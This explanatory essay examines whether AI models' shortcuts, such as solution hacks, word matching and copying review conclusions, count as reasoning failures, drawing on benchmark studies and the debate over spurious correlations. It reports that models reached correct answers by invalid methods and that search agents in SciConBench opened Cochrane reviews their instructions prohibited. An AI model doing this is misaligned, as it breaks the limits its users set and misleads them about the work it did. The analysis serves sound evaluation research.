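Even when researchers find that a model used a shortcut, they disagree about what that means. Suppose a system correctly answers that a treatment works, and its log shows that it relied on the paper whose title best matched the question. One researcher may call this a failure of reasoning. Another may blame the test because word matching is enough to get full marks, and a third may see a quick method that worked.

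### Right answers by invalid routes

The argument for calling the shortcut a failure of reasoning is that the system would have chosen the same paper and given the same answer even if every other trial had found no benefit. A doctor needs answers that change when the evidence does, and a correct answer reached by matching words doesn't show that the system will provide them.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often models reach correct answers by invalid methods in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct answer a "solution hack" if the model skips the step that the problem is meant to test and uses a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. A valid method that differs from the reference solution doesn't count as a hack.

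Two chemistry solutions show the difference. In both, the model has to identify a salt and does so by trying candidates. In the valid solution, it derives an equation from the data, then tries iron, checks every stated condition and uses the equation to rule out other metals. In the hack, the unknown is a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalls thallium sulfate, confirms the 81% and stops. It never calculates the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it has no reason to reject them.

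Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. A panel of three models judged the solutions. The table shows the results for seven of the eleven.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers that the panel judged hacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
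| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The often-quoted range of 8.2% to 44.1% makes the problem look more variable than it is among strong models. GPT-4.1's 44.1% is a share of only 30 to 35 correct answers. Without GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the range is 8.2% to 23.9%.

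The share of solutions the panel flagged rose with difficulty, from 2.2% for easy textbook problems to 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include wrong answers as well as right ones. A test that is too hard for a model to solve properly may therefore reward guessing more than an easy one does.

### How the panel judged validity

The panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged a solution if two of the models voted to. To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had scientists with PhDs label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It caught 61% of the solutions that the experts called hacks, and it flagged 17% of those they called clean. Only one expert labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. If they would have agreed on 80% of the solutions, the panel agreed with an expert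 nearly as often as another expert would have.

Ren and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks (40) than it raised false alarms (32). But that balance depends on how common hacks are, and experts had called about a third of this sample hacked. If a share *h* of some other set of solutions is hacked and the error rates stay the same, the panel will flag:

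$$0.61\,h+0.17\,(1-h)$$

The share of correct answers that the panel flags equals the share that were hacked, *h*, when *h* is about 0.30. The panel undercounts hacks when *h* is higher and overcounts them when it is lower. If 10 of 100 correct answers were hacked, the panel would flag about 6 of them along with 15 clean ones, for a total of 21%, the same percentage reported for GPT-5.5.

The true false-alarm rate is probably lower than 17%, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier detector's counts for this sampling, its hack rates rose in all three subjects. This increase supports their claim, but the correction covers wrong answers as well as right ones, so for correct answers alone, the published shares could be too high or too low.

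Another problem with Gemini's 8.2% is that its solutions were harder to flag. No model judged its own solutions, so both remaining judges had to vote against a Gemini solution to flag it. For most other models, two votes out of three were enough.

The definition is also open to dispute. In one problem, the model gets a 32-digit number and must find the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer right, even though the model avoided the method that the problem's writer probably had in mind.

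This objection matters even more for questions about published papers. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions. They conclude that the audit should not be used where the intended method is to recall or retrieve the answer. A literature-grounded system is meant to retrieve, so an auditor can't call its use of a published conclusion invalid without knowing what the question was meant to test.

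### What a score shows about ability

Another response is to blame the test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know.

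In another example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. Their poor control of their hands hides what they know. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar.

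Firestone mainly discusses machines that fail at recognising images, and mentions success for the wrong reasons as the more familiar problem. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to both successes and failures. A student who cheats can pass a test without the knowledge, and an anxious student can fail despite having it. They complain that researchers often doubt a language model's successes but take its failures at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a single test result can neither establish nor disprove a capacity.

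Models can fail for trivial reasons, such as how they are tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked them which sentence was better English. The medical model that struggled with long documents in MedEvidence is a similar case.

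If a test can be passed by matching words, a score of 90% doesn't show whether a system can weigh evidence, because even a system with that ability may not have needed to use it. The fault is in the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Even a difference between two scores can mislead, as when one model rejects more false claims than another mainly because it is stricter about all claims, true or false.

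The problem with this view is that it can explain away any result. It lets a model's admirers blame every failure on the format and sceptics attribute every success to a shortcut. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a stalemate of this kind between people who think success on a task entails the capacity and people who think no amount of success could.

Researchers can test whether an obstacle caused a failure by removing it and seeing whether the system then succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Similarly, researchers can test whether a high score came from matching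 words by removing those words and seeing whether the score falls.

A fair comparison also requires a realistic view of human performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated view of human competence. The clinicians who answered MedEvidence questions got more than a quarter of them wrong, so a model with a similar error rate isn't necessarily reasoning worse than a doctor.

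### How much a correct answer counts

Bayes's theorem can quantify how little an easy test shows. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses a standard form of the theorem to do this for scientific results that merely look convincing. Applied to a literature test, that form compares two explanations of a correct answer *C*: that the system weighs evidence (*W*) or that it matches words (*M*).

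$$\frac{P(W\mid C)}{P(M\mid C)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(C\mid W)}{P(C\mid M)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a correct answer is from a system that weighs evidence than from one that matches words. If the ratio is 1, a correct answer should not change anyone's opinion of the system.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use made-up success rates to compare two methods of reconstructing what a person saw from brain activity. The sound method produces a realistic picture 95% of the time, and the other, which hardly uses the brain data, does so 90% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that a method is sound. In a second test, each method's output has to identify the true picture among 100 candidates. The sound method succeeds 90% of the time and the other 1%, a ratio of 90, so success on this test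 is much stronger evidence.

The table does the same for three kinds of test question, again with invented rates. An ordinary question shares many words with the accepted paper. A hardened question shares few words with the accepted paper and comes with wrong papers that share many. An obscure question is worded so vaguely that even a careful system usually gets it wrong. The last column assumes the two explanations were equally likely beforehand.

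| Question | Correct if the system weighs evidence | Correct if it matches words | Ratio for a correct answer | Ratio for a wrong answer | Chance that it weighs evidence, after one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Hardened | 75% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Obscure | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.93 | 55% |

If the chance that the system weighs evidence starts at 50%, a correct answer to the ordinary question raises it to only 53%. A wrong answer is more informative, since it cancels out about six correct ones. The obscure question is nearly as uninformative as the ordinary one, even though word matching usually fails on it. Making a question harder helps only if it lowers the word matcher's accuracy much more than the careful system's.

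The gap widens quickly over a whole test if the questions are independent. On 20 ordinary questions, a system that weighs evidence would typically get 18 right and 2 wrong:

$$1.125^{18}\times 0.5^{2}\approx 2.1$$

On 20 hardened questions, it would typically get 15 right and 5 wrong:

$$3^{15}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{5}=3^{10}\approx 59{,}000$$

The second figure is far too high because it treats the successes as independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that they aren't if they all depend on the same shortcut. If there is a 5% chance that the test's makers left a clue in every hardened question, and a word matcher using that clue would do just as well as a careful system, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many questions they add. Several smaller tests by different makers would be more convincing than one large test.

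Test makers can estimate the denominator by running a shortcut alone, such as BM25 or a claim-only model, but the estimate applies only to that shortcut. The numerator is harder to measure because it requires a system already known to weigh evidence, for which human experts are the obvious substitute.

A real system may also check some claims in full and use a shortcut for others, and the calculation above doesn't cover such a mixture. The calculation is still useful for comparing tests, because a question that can't distinguish a system that always checks from one that always uses a shortcut won't distinguish the cases in between.

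### Shortcuts as sound methods

One defence of shortcuts is that good researchers use them too. If a doctor asks whether cognitive behavioural therapy helps cancer patients with insomnia, a competent researcher first looks for a recent systematic review. If there is a good one, starting again from the trials would take months and probably produce a worse answer. By this standard, the search agent that lost a third of its score when a filter hid the Cochrane reviews had been using the best method available.

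The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a general case for simple rules, based on the idea of ecological rationality. A rule is ecologically rational if it suits its environment. A simple rule may ignore most of the available information and still do as well as a more complex method, or better, because it has fewer chances to mistake noise for a pattern. Matching exact words was a good rule in the company records where BM25 beat dense retrieval but a poor one in BRIGHT, so judging whether the rule is rational requires looking at the environment too.

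In *Break the Chain*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to language models. They object to treating every shortcut as a spurious correlation, because people rely on shortcuts in daily life and clinical decisions, and a model that skips steps needs less computation. Their dataset, ShortcutQA, has 449 problems, each with a full solution and a shorter one. The shorter solutions to the mathematical problems use approximation, substitution or a special case.

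Ren and colleagues would call some of these solutions hacks, because they object to inferring a general result from a few cases. Both judgements can be right. Trying one number in a multiple-choice question with four formulas may eliminate three of them. This is good exam technique, but it doesn't prove the fourth formula, which could also be wrong if the question is faulty.

The experiments in *Break the Chain* support the defence of shortcuts less than its argument does. Ding and colleagues scrambled the order of the sentences in the worked examples they gave ChatGPT, but kept all the steps. Its scores on 11 tests changed by no more than three percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT scored 74.2% with scrambled examples and 37.5% when they gave it no examples and told it to leave out the steps. The order of the steps seems to have mattered little, but these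 figures give no reason to think the steps themselves were unnecessary.

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) examines when models rely on words shared with the question. One problem asks how many apples Judy has. Some statements help answer it, such as "Judy has 2 more apples than Walter". An irrelevant one is about Judy's mother, and a model that looks for Judy's name may use it by mistake.

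In the first comparison, on problems from GSM8K, GPT-4 used an irrelevant statement 35.5% of the time when it contained the name in the question and 21.1% when it didn't. For PaLM 2, a Google model, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%.

In the main experiment, each problem took five steps to solve. Aoki and colleagues supplied the correct steps up to some point and recorded whether the model chose the right statement next or a misleading one. Models chose the misleading statement more often when they were further from the answer. This pattern was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a model can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and uses word overlap when the answer is further away than that.

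Starting with keywords seems sensible, since a researcher new to a subject does the same and becomes more selective after learning what to look for. But when they were far from the answer, the four models, all now very old, typically chose the misleading statement more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Because the experimenters designed the statements to mislead, this result shows a weakness but doesn't show that word overlap is a bad guide to ordinary problems.

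If newer search agents follow the same pattern, their most superficial decisions are about which papers to read, where mistakes do the most harm.

Looking up the answer in a review works only if someone has already weighed the trials and no important trial has come out since. A competent researcher checks both conditions, makes sure that the review covers the right patients, and tells the doctor where the conclusion came from. A system that repeats a review's conclusion as if it had worked it out from the trials misleads its user about how much independent checking has been done.

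### What makes a correlation spurious

Much of the disagreement depends on the word "spurious". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict definition for tests of language understanding. They argue that no single feature of a text, such as one word, should give any information about the right label. If there are two labels *y*, then for every feature *x_i*:

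$$P(y\mid x_i)=0.5$$

Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They therefore want a test in which reviews containing "amazing" are negative as often as they are positive. They accept that the word is a useful clue if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but it becomes a problem when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands them.

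They also show how such clues get into a test. Suppose its writers start from balanced examples but throw out a share *r* of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", because these seem unnatural. Of the remaining reviews with that word, the share that are positive is:

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is one half when *r* is 0, as it should be, and two thirds when *r* is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share unchanged and only makes it easier to detect.

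Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats very different correlations alike. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" leaves it positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. The link between "pizza" and praise is spurious in a causal sense, because changing the word doesn't change the label. It is also less likely to hold in other reviews than the link between "amazing" and praise, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

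Eisenstein also shows that the strict definition holds only under perfect balance. Even in a very simple invented grammar, negated sentences have to be exactly as common as plain ones among both the positive and the negative examples. A word can also pass the strict test and still determine the label. In a balanced dataset, for example, "not" alone doesn't predict the label, but adding it to a sentence reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations can't be identified from statistics alone, without knowledge of the task.

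The causal test works well for the aspirin question. If an editor replaces "aspirin" with "acetylsalicylic acid" throughout a trial report, its BM25 score falls even though the trial is just as relevant. If the editor writes "ibuprofen" instead, the score falls in the same way, but this time it should, because the report is now about a different drug. Relevance depends on the drug, and its link to the spelling is spurious, so a good retriever would lower the score only for the second edit.

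Under the strict definition, a retrieval test would need enough irrelevant papers containing the question's words that those words gave no hint of which papers were relevant. That might be a good way to examine a reader, but no real collection of papers looks like that, and a search engine that ignored the question's words would be useless.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked at what researchers mean in practice. They read 287 papers, in work that first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and found that only 12 of them (4%) used a causal definition. The others gave one or more of four reasons for objecting to a correlation:

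| Objection to the correlation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 44% |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 18% |

These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the moon, but the brightness could still predict the tide fairly well. Shared words in a literature search are just as hard to classify. They work in many collections and people use them often, but they are irrelevant to whether a trial was well run, and relying on them can do harm if a doctor acts on the wrong paper.

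Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what developers and users expect of the model. This is convincing as a description of the field, but it doesn't make every expectation equally good. If a test's makers say they are measuring the ability to weigh trials, they can't reasonably count an answer as a success when the model reached it by matching a title.

### Where the views part

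Whether a shortcut is a failure of reasoning depends largely on the stated task. Finding a current review is the right way to give a doctor the best available answer, but it avoids the work if the task is to reach a conclusion from the trials. Using a review shouldn't count as a failure if the system was never instructed to work from the trials. It should count as one for the agents in SciConBench, which opened Cochrane reviews even though their instructions prohibited it.

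People also disagree about how much conditions will change. Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in conditions don't affect it, including changes the system never meets. Different shortcuts withstand different changes. A system that looks up reviews may cope with a reworded question but miss a large new trial that overturns the review. A system that matches words might find the new trial if the trial report uses the same terms as the question. People who defend shortcuts tend to have stable conditions in mind, but medical evidence changes with every important trial.

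It also matters whether the system could have done better if it had to. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* by asking models whether one sentence follows from another. In one set of questions, they added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, because models tend to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 58.3%, and adding worked examples raised it to 67.3%.

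On other questions, reasoning made GPT-4 worse. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the words "the senators contacted the artists", but it doesn't mean that they did. GPT-4 got 73.5% of such cases right when it answered directly and 61.3% when it reasoned first. Asking a model to reason first is therefore not a reliable way to find out what it can do.

Ren and colleagues tried a more direct approach with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their strictest prompt told the models to plan a derivation and mark each key step as derived or guessed, and it let them decline to answer. The models then declined 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but correct answers without a hack fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been using hacks on problems they could solve properly, the share of valid solutions should have risen.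 It did rise on competition mathematics with one of the milder prompts, from 51.9% to 56.2%. So the models seem to have been able to solve some of the easier problems without a hack, but rarely the hardest.

The clean-room results are the nearest equivalent for scientific literature, and they also provide little evidence that models had an ability they weren't using. Models that searched without access to the published reviews did barely better than when they answered from memory.

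A more decisive test would ask each question twice, first with a current review in the collection, then with the same review and a large new trial that changes the conclusion. Someone who uses reviews sensibly would rely on the review the first time and revise its conclusion the second time. A system that gave the review's answer both times would be relying on the shortcut even when it no longer worked.
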